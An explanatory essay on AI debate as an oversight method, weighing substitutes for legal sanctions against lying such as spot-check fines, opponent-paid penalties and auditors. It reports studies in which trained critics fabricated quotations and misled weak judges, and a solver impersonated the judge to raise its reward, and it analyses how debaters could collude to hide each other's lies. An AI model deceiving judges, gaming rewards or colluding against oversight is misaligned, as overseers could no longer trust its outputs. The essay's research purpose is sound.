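# Substitutes for legal sanctions against lying in AI debate

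## What a lie costs in court and in an AI debate

AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge's decision about who won determines the debaters' reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the method. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems with more knowledge or better reasoning than the people overseeing them.

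AI debate resembles a trial in that each side has a reason to look for holes in the other's story. But courts also punish lying. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a lawyer who misleads a judge can be fined, lose a licence, or lose the trust of the judges who will hear the next case. A debater whose lie is discovered usually loses only that debate. Researchers have therefore proposed outside penalties, which add to a lost verdict or outlast it. The proposals include imposing large fines after spot-checks of a few claims, questioning earlier copies of a debater, comparing its statements across debates, giving debaters lasting identities with track records, auditing stored transcripts later, and paying other models to find deception. The legal sanctions that these penalties would stand in for are themselves less consistent than their reputation suggests.

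### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version of the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Whatever one debater gains the other loses (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater simply tries to maximise its chance of winning.

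The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. An episode is one complete debate, from question to verdict. Training consists of many episodes of self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides and the training algorithm makes winning moves more likely. Once training is over, the developers can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

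The case for AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a falsehood must keep it consistent with everything else the judge might learn, and the opponent chooses which details to challenge. Irving and colleagues give the example of a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest debater says it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who says it shows a dog, calls the eye a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below that spot. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal. If lies can generally be refuted this way, both debaters tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

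Experiments are needed to test whether lies do collapse. The one formal test of 2018 used a small image classifier as the judge and showed it six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a dishonest one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its claim during the game. Neither player could fake a pixel, so the experiment tested the selective use of evidence more than outright lying.

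Later results are mixed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, report that debate has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but had not done so when there was little or no such gap. They also describe a direct threat to the central claim, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation. An honest debater facing one may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge why. Buhl and colleagues believe that a newer form of debate avoids the problem, though only for questions whose answers do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities used to reach them.

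### What a losing debater has left to lose

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

Suppose instead that expedited service takes two months, and Bob knows it. He can concede and lose, or he can say "two weeks" anyway. If Alice exposes the lie and convinces the judge, he loses, just as he would have by conceding. Otherwise he wins. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and *p* is the chance that Alice succeeds, then conceding is worth 0 and lying is worth 1 − *p* on average. Lying is therefore better unless Alice is certain to succeed.

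If Alice has a sound case for Alaska, however, she could win honestly, and an exposed lie would lose her the verdict. So the threat of losing deters debaters with a good honest case from lying, but has almost no effect on a debater who is already losing.

Irving and colleagues reply that nobody assigns Bob the wrong side. Both debaters choose their own answers, so training should teach Bob to open with the best destination and never need the lie. This is a fair description of equilibrium, but it is less reassuring about debates during training, before equilibrium is reached, or about any debate in which a debater opens with an honest mistake and then discovers it. They also suggest telling the judge to punish statements that the other debater has shown to be misleading, even where this leaves the original question unanswered. But the judge punishes Bob by ruling against him, and he would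 have lost without the lie anyway.

An outside penalty changes the sum. If exposure also costs Bob a fine *F*, lying is worth (1 − *p*) − *pF*, which falls below zero once *F* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. When nine lies in ten come out, a fine of one-ninth of the stake is enough. When half come out, the fine has to match the whole stake, and when one in ten comes out it has to be nine times the stake. (Whether designers can add such a fine without spoiling a zero-sum game is a dispute of its own.)

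### The costs that courts add

The most serious legal consequence of lying in court is prosecution. Under US federal law, a person commits perjury by saying something under oath that they do not believe is true, if it matters to the case. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Judges can also fine or jail people who disobey or obstruct them, which is contempt of court.

Lawyers do not usually speak under oath, but other rules cover them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the facts have support and the legal arguments have a basis. A judge who finds otherwise can impose a sanction, such as a fine, an order to take a course, or a referral to the body that licenses lawyers. The main purpose of these sanctions is deterrence. In a 2005 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, 44%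 of federal trial judges called deterrence the rule's only proper purpose, and another 55% named it alongside compensation.

Lawyers who lie in court separately face professional discipline. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which US states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement to a court, leave such a statement uncorrected, or offer evidence they know to be false. State authorities enforce the rule with penalties ranging from a reprimand to disbarment, the loss of the right to practise. Lying can also damage a lawyer's reputation, though no agency records this damage. Trial lawyers appear before the same judges repeatedly, and a judge who has caught one false citation will presumably read that lawyer's next brief more carefully.

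People are rarely sentenced for perjury in federal court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, in *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline*, counted 62,097 federal cases in fiscal year 2025 with a sentencing guideline on record. The perjury guideline was the main one in 13 of them, about one in 4,800, and played some part in 18. The contempt guideline appeared in seven. These counts leave out state courts, where most American trials take place, and they may miss convictions that judges sentenced under other guidelines. Federal judges more often punish a lie as part of the sentence for another crime. In the same year, 1,355 people, 2.2% of those with complete records, received a longer recommended sentence for obstructing justice. That category includes lying at one's own trial, threatening witnesses and destroying evidence, and the Commission does not count these separately.

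Discipline of lawyers is somewhat more common but still rare. California has the largest bar in the United States, with 278,430 licensed lawyers according to the State Bar of California's *At a Glance*. The State Bar's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports that in the year to June 2025 the bar's prosecutors opened 21,205 cases and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, 69 of whom lost their licences. That is roughly one lawyer in 1,800, for misconduct of every kind, including theft of client money. *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*, from Lawyers Mutual, gives higher rates in older national figures, between 0.22% and 0.38% of all lawyers each year from 1998 on.

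The California figures also cover cases in which a judge had already sanctioned a lawyer. That year, lawyers reported 143 sanctions against themselves, and courts and others reported 78, probably with some overlap. Prosecutors closed 222 files of this type, 183 of them without action. Seven cases ended in discipline, and the few that reached the bar's own court had taken about four years on average.

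None of this shows whether the penalties work, because nobody knows how many lies there were to punish. Perjury sentences would be rare if the threat of prison kept nearly every witness honest, but also if witnesses lied freely and prosecutors gave priority to other cases.

### Invented citations as a test of deterrence

The best recent evidence comes from fake case citations, which are unusually easy to prove false. Since 2023, lawyers have been filing court papers that cite cases an AI system made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first federal case of this kind, nine of the cited decisions were fictitious. The judge sanctioned the lawyers with penalties meant to deter others as well.

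They did not, or not enough. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about such filings from around the world. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal software firm Vaquill (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

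Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, blames the sanctions. Judges have treated similar conduct in very different ways, some imposing nothing at all, and individual fines in the federal cases Rodriguez collected ran from $250 to $7,500. Against that stands the time a lawyer saves, in every case, by not checking. A federal court in Indiana had already concluded in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", a ruling quoted by Princeton CITP, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

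This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the figures count the filings that courts caught, at a time when lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms used it for some part of their work. The rate of invented citations per AI-assisted brief could have fallen while the total rose. Second, most of these lawyers were careless rather than lying, because they did not know the cases were fake. The fines failed to deter them from skipping a tedious check, which is better evidence about small, irregular penalties for a convenient daily shortcut than about a witness considering a deliberate lie.

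Penalties have since grown. Of fifteen decisions about lawyers that Charlotin listed for the two weeks to 6 May 2026, seven carried a money penalty. The largest was $17,200, with a referral to the state bar. The other eight decisions brought warnings, struck briefs, compulsory training or orders to explain. *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, from the UIC Law Library, describes an order for more than $55,000 in the other side's legal fees. It is unknown whether sums like that change behaviour, partly because nobody gathers the data. *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, points out that American courts have no central reporting of sanctions.

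### Six properties of a legal sanction

Six properties distinguish a legal sanction from simply losing the case, though few sanctions have all six. They are useful for judging the substitutes because the basic debate game has almost none of them.

1. **A cost larger than the stake in the case.** Years in prison outweigh most of what a witness could gain by lying in a civil suit, and by the arithmetic above the cost has to be that large whenever exposure is less likely than not. The fines for invented citations show what happens without it. In basic debate the cost of an exposed lie never exceeds the stake, because it is the stake.

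2. **Persistence across cases.** In Washington State every disciplinary action, down to the mildest admonition, leaves a permanent public record, according to Washington State Bar News, in its *2025 Snapshot* (2026). In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months over invented citations. Debates, by contrast, are independent games. Irving and colleagues allow that debaters might draw on information from past debates, but argue that in a zero-sum game this leaves optimal play unchanged.

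3. **An investigator independent of the opponent.** In a January 2026 decision, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described finding eight faulty citations in a motion, then waiting to see whether the other side's lawyers would notice them too. Courts do lean on the opponent. The ABA Journal, in *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, reports judges admonishing lawyers who failed to spot the other side's fake cases, and in at least two cases refusing them fees or other relief. But a judge, a prosecutor or a state bar can act when the opponent misses the lie. In a debate the opponent is the only investigator, and under self-play it is a copy of the liar, likely to share its blind spots.

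4. **Reach back in time.** California's prosecutors charged the lawyer Drexel Bradshaw in 2016 over the handling of an elderly client's property. A review panel cleared Bradshaw in 2018. In July 2025 the state's Supreme Court ordered disbarment, in part for wilful misrepresentations to several courts. Nine years is slow, and it is also a long time for a liar to stay worried. A debater has nothing to worry about after the verdict, since the reward is fixed by then and training has moved on.

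5. **Proof of knowing falsehood.** Perjury and Model Rule 3.3 both require that the speaker knew the statement was false, which protects honest mistakes and makes convictions hard to get (perjury law also lets through answers that are literally true but misleading). Rule 11 asks only whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, and many judges have applied it to lawyers who had no idea their citations were invented. For AI debaters the question is harder still. A false statement may be a lie or a plain error, and a penalty that falls on both gives a debater reason to avoid saying anything definite. With an obfuscated argument there may be no single statement that the debater knew to be false.

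6. **A bearer who cares about the loss.** Prison and disbarment work because people mind losing years, income and standing. Many people also dislike lying in itself, and Irving and colleagues warn that machine-learning agents may lack that inclination. A debater has no savings and no career. For a model in training, a fine is a number that the training algorithm uses to make the punished behaviour less likely, and the model need not mind it for this to work. But the number does nothing once training stops. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the system throughout its deployment, to stop its honesty from drifting, and under that arrangement a later penalty would still have something to act on. A fine that arrives after a developer has retired the model falls on nobody.

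## Adding a penalty to a game that one debater must lose

Subtracting a fine for lying from a debater's reward changes the game for both debaters. Basic debate is zero-sum, so neither debater has any reason to spare the other. If a fine takes points from one debater and gives them to nobody, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the debaters share an interest in avoiding fines. Whether this shared interest would spoil the debate depends largely on who receives the fine and whether the fined debater chose its own side.

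### The case for fully opposed rewards

Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher who has studied the game theory of debate, argued in 2020 that debate needs fully opposed rewards and that well-meant improvements can break it. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski quotes the argument in full in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* before disagreeing with it. Kovařík's example is a rule that penalises both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively. Suppose a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would add 5% to the debater's chance of winning and create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge would declare a draw, but keep quiet about it if confusion would make both debaters lose.

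The numbers are consistent if the 5% applies to debates in which the judge is not confused. If a debater with an even chance of winning speaks, it wins 55% of the nine debates in ten that stay clear, which is 49.5% of all debates. Counting a draw as half a win brings the total to 54.5%, clearly better than the 50% it would get by staying silent. Under the double-loss rule the total stays at 49.5%, slightly worse than silence. A debater whose chance of winning was below 45% would still speak. So the rule silences a debater who is level or ahead, and that debater ought to be the honest one when the proposal is fatally flawed.

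Kovařík concludes more generally that once the rewards are not fully opposed, debaters have to weigh exposing each other's flaws against protecting their combined reward. Kovařík suggests imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and being wary of any change that would give such people a conflict of interest.

Kovařík and Carey's earlier paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), presents a formal model in which the debaters have opposed rewards. Each debater answers a question with a number, and both then reveal facts to a judge, who forms an estimate. A debater's reward is its opponent's distance from that estimate minus its own. If the judge settles on 0.7, a debater who answered 0.8 is off by 0.1 and one who answered 0.4 is off by 0.3, so the first receives 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. Kovařík and Carey leave lies about the facts out of the model because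 a debater would never gain from lying if the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test and penalise it. They therefore assume a working sanction from the start.

Demski objects that the 2020 example concerns a penalty for unclear debates, not for lying. A penalty for unclear debates falls on both sides, including a debater who only made an honest objection, while a penalty for a proven lie falls on the liar. Penalizing lies still makes the game non-zero-sum, but an honest debater would be penalized only if the judge made a mistake.

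### Making it worthwhile to concede

Demski proposes a different game that is deliberately not zero-sum. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. The debate may end at random after any turn, and it ends when nobody has more to say. The judge assesses each new argument as it arrives, assuming that nobody will defeat it later. A debater whose argument seems to defeat the previous one earns 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0. Points add up over the whole debate.

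In Demski's illustration, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for the office instead. The judge agrees, so the first AI has −2 points and the second has 1. The first AI then answers that a friend could take the kitten, and that the people at work are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge agrees again, which brings both to −1. The second AI has no honest reply left, so it concedes and loses no more points.

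Adding up points throughout the debate gives even a debater who is already losing a reason not to lie, because each new lie risks another 2 points, whatever happened before.

The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate ends at random. Suppose a defeated debater lost only 1 point. After losing an exchange, it could answer with a convincing lie, earn 1 point, and lose that point only if the opponent refuted the lie before the debate ended. If the chance of ending after each turn is *q*, and the opponent refutes every lie it can, the lie earns 1 − (1 − *q*) = *q* points on average, which is always above zero. With a loss of 2, the average is 1 − 2(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is below zero as long as *q* is under one half. Any loss above 1/(1 − *q*) would make the average negative. If *q* is 0.1, that means a loss of just over 1.1 points.

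But the same 2 points can silence an honest debater, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments. Suppose the first debater lies and the second has a true refutation. The second gains 1 point by speaking, but loses 2 if the first answers with a false rebuttal that convinces the judge. If the chance of that is *d*, speaking gains the second debater 1 − 2*d* points on average, which is positive only when *d* is below one half. When *d* is higher, the second debater does better by staying silent, and the lie goes unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

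Shah's wider objection was that the scoring rule solves no problem that ordinary scoring leaves unsolved. If every argument has some rebuttal that would convince the judge, nothing in the debate separates honest arguments from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. If some true arguments have no convincing rebuttal, an honest debater will eventually make one, provided the debate is long enough, so zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty. Demski conceded most of this, added a note to the essay saying so, and wrote that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the scoring to be useful.

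Demski still left open the possibility that convincing lies exist for every question but are harder to find than true arguments. A model in training might then learn to be honest first and have no easy route to lying afterwards. This argument is about how training unfolds rather than about equilibrium, and Demski admits that it would be hard to become confident in it. But debates away from equilibrium are also where an outside penalty would matter most.

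### When the rules call for a liar

Demski also claimed, more directly, that zero-sum debate rules out penalties for lying. If the first debater gives the best answer, the second can win only by finding a plausible lie, so a penalty would punish it for playing its part. Demski imagined a tool that could look inside a neural network and detect reasoning aimed at deceiving the judge. In ordinary debate, penalizing such reasoning might stop training from making any progress. In Demski's own game, both debaters are supposed to be honest, so the penalty would do no harm. That advantage could disappear if the rules forced each debater to offer at least one answer before conceding, because the second might then have to lie whenever the first had answered well.

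One debater does not always have to lose. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, and if both give the true one, they tie, which is better than losing. Demski had assumed that debaters would avoid matching answers because a match rules out a win, and called the correction a significant point. When debaters choose their own answers, both can avoid a penalty for lying by telling the truth.

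A debater assigned a false answer cannot do its job and also avoid a penalty for defending false answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), describes two earlier training experiments that assigned answers to debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023 and by Arnesen and colleagues in 2024. Both used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and assigned debaters to defend the wrong one half the time. In these experiments, such a penalty would have depended on which answer the debater happened to be assigned. A debater assigned the wrong one could have escaped the penalty only by disobeying or by arguing so vaguely that it defended nothing, and training would have pushed it towards one or the other.

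Courts handle the same difficulty by treating a lawyer's statements separately from the side the lawyer represents. A defence lawyer may argue for a guilty client but, under Model Rule 3.3, may not lie for one. Designers could copy this by penalizing a debater for specific false claims rather than for the side it defends. A debater told to defend Bali could then praise the beaches and leave out the passport problem, but it would be penalized for inventing a two-week expedited service. This penalty would not stop debaters from presenting evidence selectively.

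Some designs assign a debater's side through the reward instead of an instruction. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, one debater solves a problem and the other, the critic, earns points only when the judge rejects the solution. If the solution is correct, the critic has no honest way to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post with the same title as the study, accept that the critic may lie. They say the protocol is still working correctly when this happens, because only the solver's first answer will be used after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of the truth, though real defence attorneys have less freedom than that.

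### Who receives the fine

The designers can give the fined points to the debater who exposed the lie or remove them from the game. Kovařík's warning applies when the points are removed. Suppose that debaters A and B have each told one lie, and each knows about the other's. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If only one debater exposes the other's lie, that debater wins. If both or neither do, the judge declares a tie. A debater whose lie is exposed is also fined 2 points.

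| What happens | Fine paid to nobody (A, B) | Fine paid to the opponent (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A exposes B | 1, −3 | 3, −3 |
| Only B exposes A | −3, 1 | −3, 3 |
| Both expose | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

When the opponent receives the fine, every row still adds up to zero, so the debaters cannot both gain by staying silent. When nobody receives it, each debater scores 2 points more if both stay silent than if both expose each other. But if they must decide at the same time, each does better by exposing the other, scoring 1 instead of 0 if the other stays silent and −2 instead of −3 if the other exposes too. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

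Debaters take turns, however, so the exposed debater can retaliate. Once A has exposed B, B can improve its score from −3 to −2 by exposing A. Let *q* again be the chance that the debate ends before the reply. If *q* is 10%, A gains 1 point one time in ten by exposing first and loses 2 points otherwise, an average of −1.7 against 0 for silence. Silence is better whenever the fine is above *q*/(1 − *q*), which is one-ninth of a point in this case. Raising the fine therefore strengthens the pact. If B's fine goes to A instead, exposing first earns A 3 points one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3, and silence is never better.

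The pact lasts only under three conditions. First, both debaters must have something to hide, because an honest A could expose B without risk (unless the judge might mistake A's true statements for lies, which is Shah's problem again). Second, the debate must have no known last turn. Irving and colleagues set a fixed limit, so the debater who speaks last can expose the other without being exposed in return. Its opponent therefore does better to expose it first, and the pact fails. Third, the fine must depend on the opponent exposing the lie, because silence protects neither debater if an independent checker can find the lies.

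It is also unclear whether training would ever produce the pact. Demski thinks the worry about collusion treats training too much like a human bargain. An algorithm that rewards each reply only for its immediate result will reinforce exposure, because exposure is rewarded immediately. Collusion would need an algorithm that credits a reply with everything that follows, or a model that plans ahead for its own reasons. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue similarly. They start with models that do not yet collude and try to train them without giving them a local reason to start. They would not rely on this approach for models that might already be misaligned, which "could easily collude" to fool the judge.

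There is a second reason to pay the opponent, which is that somebody has to want to look for lies. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game between a solver that gains something by misbehaving and an auditor that decides whether to check it. The rewards are not zero-sum. At the game's only equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

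(*c* − *k*) / (*c* + *w*),

where *c* is the auditor's reward for a catch, *k* is the cost of an audit and *w* is the cost of a false alarm. The solver's own penalty does not appear in the formula. If a catch earns 4 points and the two costs are 1 point each, the solver behaves well 60% of the time, however harsh its penalty. A harsher penalty only allows the auditor to check less often, because a rarer threat now deters equally well. Raising the auditor's reward from 4 to 9 points lifts good behaviour to 80%.

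Training does not reliably settle into this equilibrium, and Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training instead of relying on it. They also cite an older recommendation from law and economics to pay enforcers enough that they don't gain by colluding with offenders. A fine paid to the opponent does this automatically, because the opponent's reward for catching a lie grows with the fine.

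However, the penalty rewards any convincing accusation, true or false. A critic that convinces the judge of an invented error would also gain from the penalty, and a larger penalty would give it more reason to invent errors. Courts face a smaller risk of this kind when they order a dishonest lawyer to pay the other side's legal fees, because the fees limit what the other side can gain.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which all payments go to the opponent and nobody has to prove a lie. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's figure is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement decides whether the claim is true.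 If the estimator said 60% and the claim is true, a prover who bet "too low" collects 0.4 from the estimator, and one who bet "too high" pays the estimator 0.4. In earlier rounds, the payment depends on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other across rounds.

The estimator pays for errors that the prover can predict, so an obfuscated argument earns the prover almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover gives the correct answer to nearly all questions at equilibrium, provided that it can break them into subclaims it can answer and that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. (Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem.)

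### What training on the verdict alone has produced

An outside penalty is worth these complications only if debate does badly without one. Three studies published in 2026 trained debaters and provide some evidence on this. In the largest, by Kenton and colleagues, one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained a solver against the same judge with no critic.

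The solver without a critic learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Within the first third of training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up for many more training steps. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more valuable than the small gain of two percentage points, because on questions with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

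Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which also found that solutions improved. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier problems and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments), probably because it could already solve most of the problems. But their judge got worse as training went on. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

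Kenton and colleagues' critic picked up similar habits. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its critiques identified steps that the solver really had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic fabricated quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and easily swayed the judge. The standard prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but after training it behaved just like a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solver.

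So rewarding only the verdict improved the solver, whose answer will be used, but encouraged the critic to mislead. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think a critic's lie matters only if it corrupts the solver's training, and in these experiments the solver improved anyway. Such lies would matter more to anyone who hoped to learn from reading the debates.

The Google DeepMind team used outside penalties, though not for lying. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over. A reply without properly marked private reasoning scored −1. Nobody received the lost points, so the game as trained was not strictly zero-sum, but it still worked. This is modest evidence that Kovařík's warning does not extend to every penalty. Judging by the payoff table,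 this may be because a critic cannot escape a length penalty by going easy on the solver.

The researchers also froze the solver and used the answer key to test two ways of rewarding the critic. One version was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong itself, and it learned to do this well. Another was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them. The first result is encouraging for a penalty on attacking correct solutions, because the model can learn to recognise them and so the penalty would not simply punish ignorance. The second is a reason for caution about letting the same judge decide when to impose the penalty.

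In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate in a much smaller experiment and found almost no improvement from training. They trained Llama models, starting with a one-billion-parameter model, on questions about long passages. Two stronger models supplied the correct answers. The estimator trained in each of up to 100 rounds to bring its probabilities closer to the truth, and the prover trained in every fifth round. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

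Guan and Hou conclude that a model may not be able to learn from incentives that work in theory, though they do not think the result refutes the protocol. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence does not really support that, since they tested only small models in shallow debates, and in the sample debate they print, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the original claim. They also trained the estimator on its own errors without giving the prover a matching reward, so they largely did not test the transfer between opponents that defines the protocol. The experiment shows that weak models play this game badly, but leaves open how capable models would respond to its penalties.

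Wells and colleagues suggest a remedy for their own critic that comes close to a legal sanction: a large penalty whenever the solver can show that a critique is spurious. They have not yet reported a test of it. The penalty would rightly punish the critic for false claims but not for arguing its side. However, a judge swayed by harsh language is poorly suited to decide whether a critique is spurious, so the penalty needs a more reliable checker than the judge who gave the verdict.

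## Large fines for lies found by spot-checks

A checker more reliable than the judge is usually too expensive to use on every claim, but designers can use one for spot-checks. After a debate, auditors pick some of the debaters' factual claims at random and check each one, for example through an expert's review, an experiment or a search of the original records. If a claim turns out to be a lie, the debater loses whatever it gained from the lie and is fined as well. Because auditors don't check most claims, the fine for each lie they catch has to be large enough to make up for the lies they miss.

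### How large the fine must be

The logic comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected value, allowing for the chance and cost of punishment, is higher than the value of anything else they could do. The same reasoning fits a losing debater deciding whether to lie. Four numbers matter:

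- *q*, the audit rate, is the probability that auditors check a given claim.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the probability that a check identifies a lie as a lie.
- *g* is what the debater gains from an uncaught lie.
- *L* is the fine.

The sum is the same as for Bob's lie about expedited service, with *qd* as the chance of exposure. Lying does not pay when

*qdL* ≥ (1 − *qd*)*g*.

The left-hand side is the effective penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that auditors check the claim and detect the lie. If auditors check 5% of claims and recognise 60% of the lies they check, they catch 3% of lies. If an uncaught lie is worth one win, the fine must then be at least 0.97/0.03, or about 32 wins.

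*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same condition for an AI model that must justify its proposals to an auditor, and adds that the fine can be smaller if a convincing false justification takes more work than an honest one. This should help in debate, where a liar has to keep its story consistent under attack.

A fine of 32 times the gain is unusual but has precedent. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100, so the total for a $3 toll can be about 34 times the amount evaded.

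Becker also explains why enforcers might prefer rare, heavy punishments. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy would then be a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Das and colleagues reach a compatible result in their model, where a higher penalty never leaves the auditor worse off. But they assume that audits never punish a truthful person, though real audits sometimes would.

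### What false alarms cost an honest debater

Suppose 1% of checks on honest claims wrongly find a lie. An honest debater that makes 20 claims faces one check per debate on average, so it is wrongly fined about once in 100 debates. With a fine of 32 wins, it loses an average of 0.32 wins per debate.

Auditing more claims allows a smaller fine, but it also exposes the honest debater to more checks, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the fine is the smallest that deters lying and *a* is the false-alarm rate, an honest debater loses an average of *a*(1 − *qd*)*g*/*d* in fines per claim. Checking half of all claims instead of 5% lowers the average loss per debate only from 0.32 to 0.23, and checking every claim lowers it to 0.13. Halving the false-alarm rate while still checking 5% of claims lowers it to 0.16. Designers should therefore probably spend money on making checks more accurate before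 adding more of them.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. Fines discourage lying only to the extent that a lie is more likely to be fined than an honest claim, and that difference depends on *d* − *a*. If auditors flag honest claims as often as lies, no fine deters lying.

Using a language model as the auditor might make this worse. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes a test in which models judged a reporter's honesty from a verified record. Three large models reliably lowered their estimate when a check failed, but did not reliably raise it when a check passed. Their verdicts on honest reporters shifted with irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer in a single token, so a model allowed to reason first might do better.

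### Why training blunts a rare fine

Becker notes a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used on debaters, has a similar bias because the algorithm learns from a limited sample of rewards. A fine of 2 wins on half of all lies averages one win per lie, with a standard deviation of 1. A fine of 32 wins on 3% of lies has about the same average but a standard deviation of about 5.5. To estimate that average with a standard error of 0.1, the algorithm needs around 100 lies with the small fine and 3,000 with the large one.

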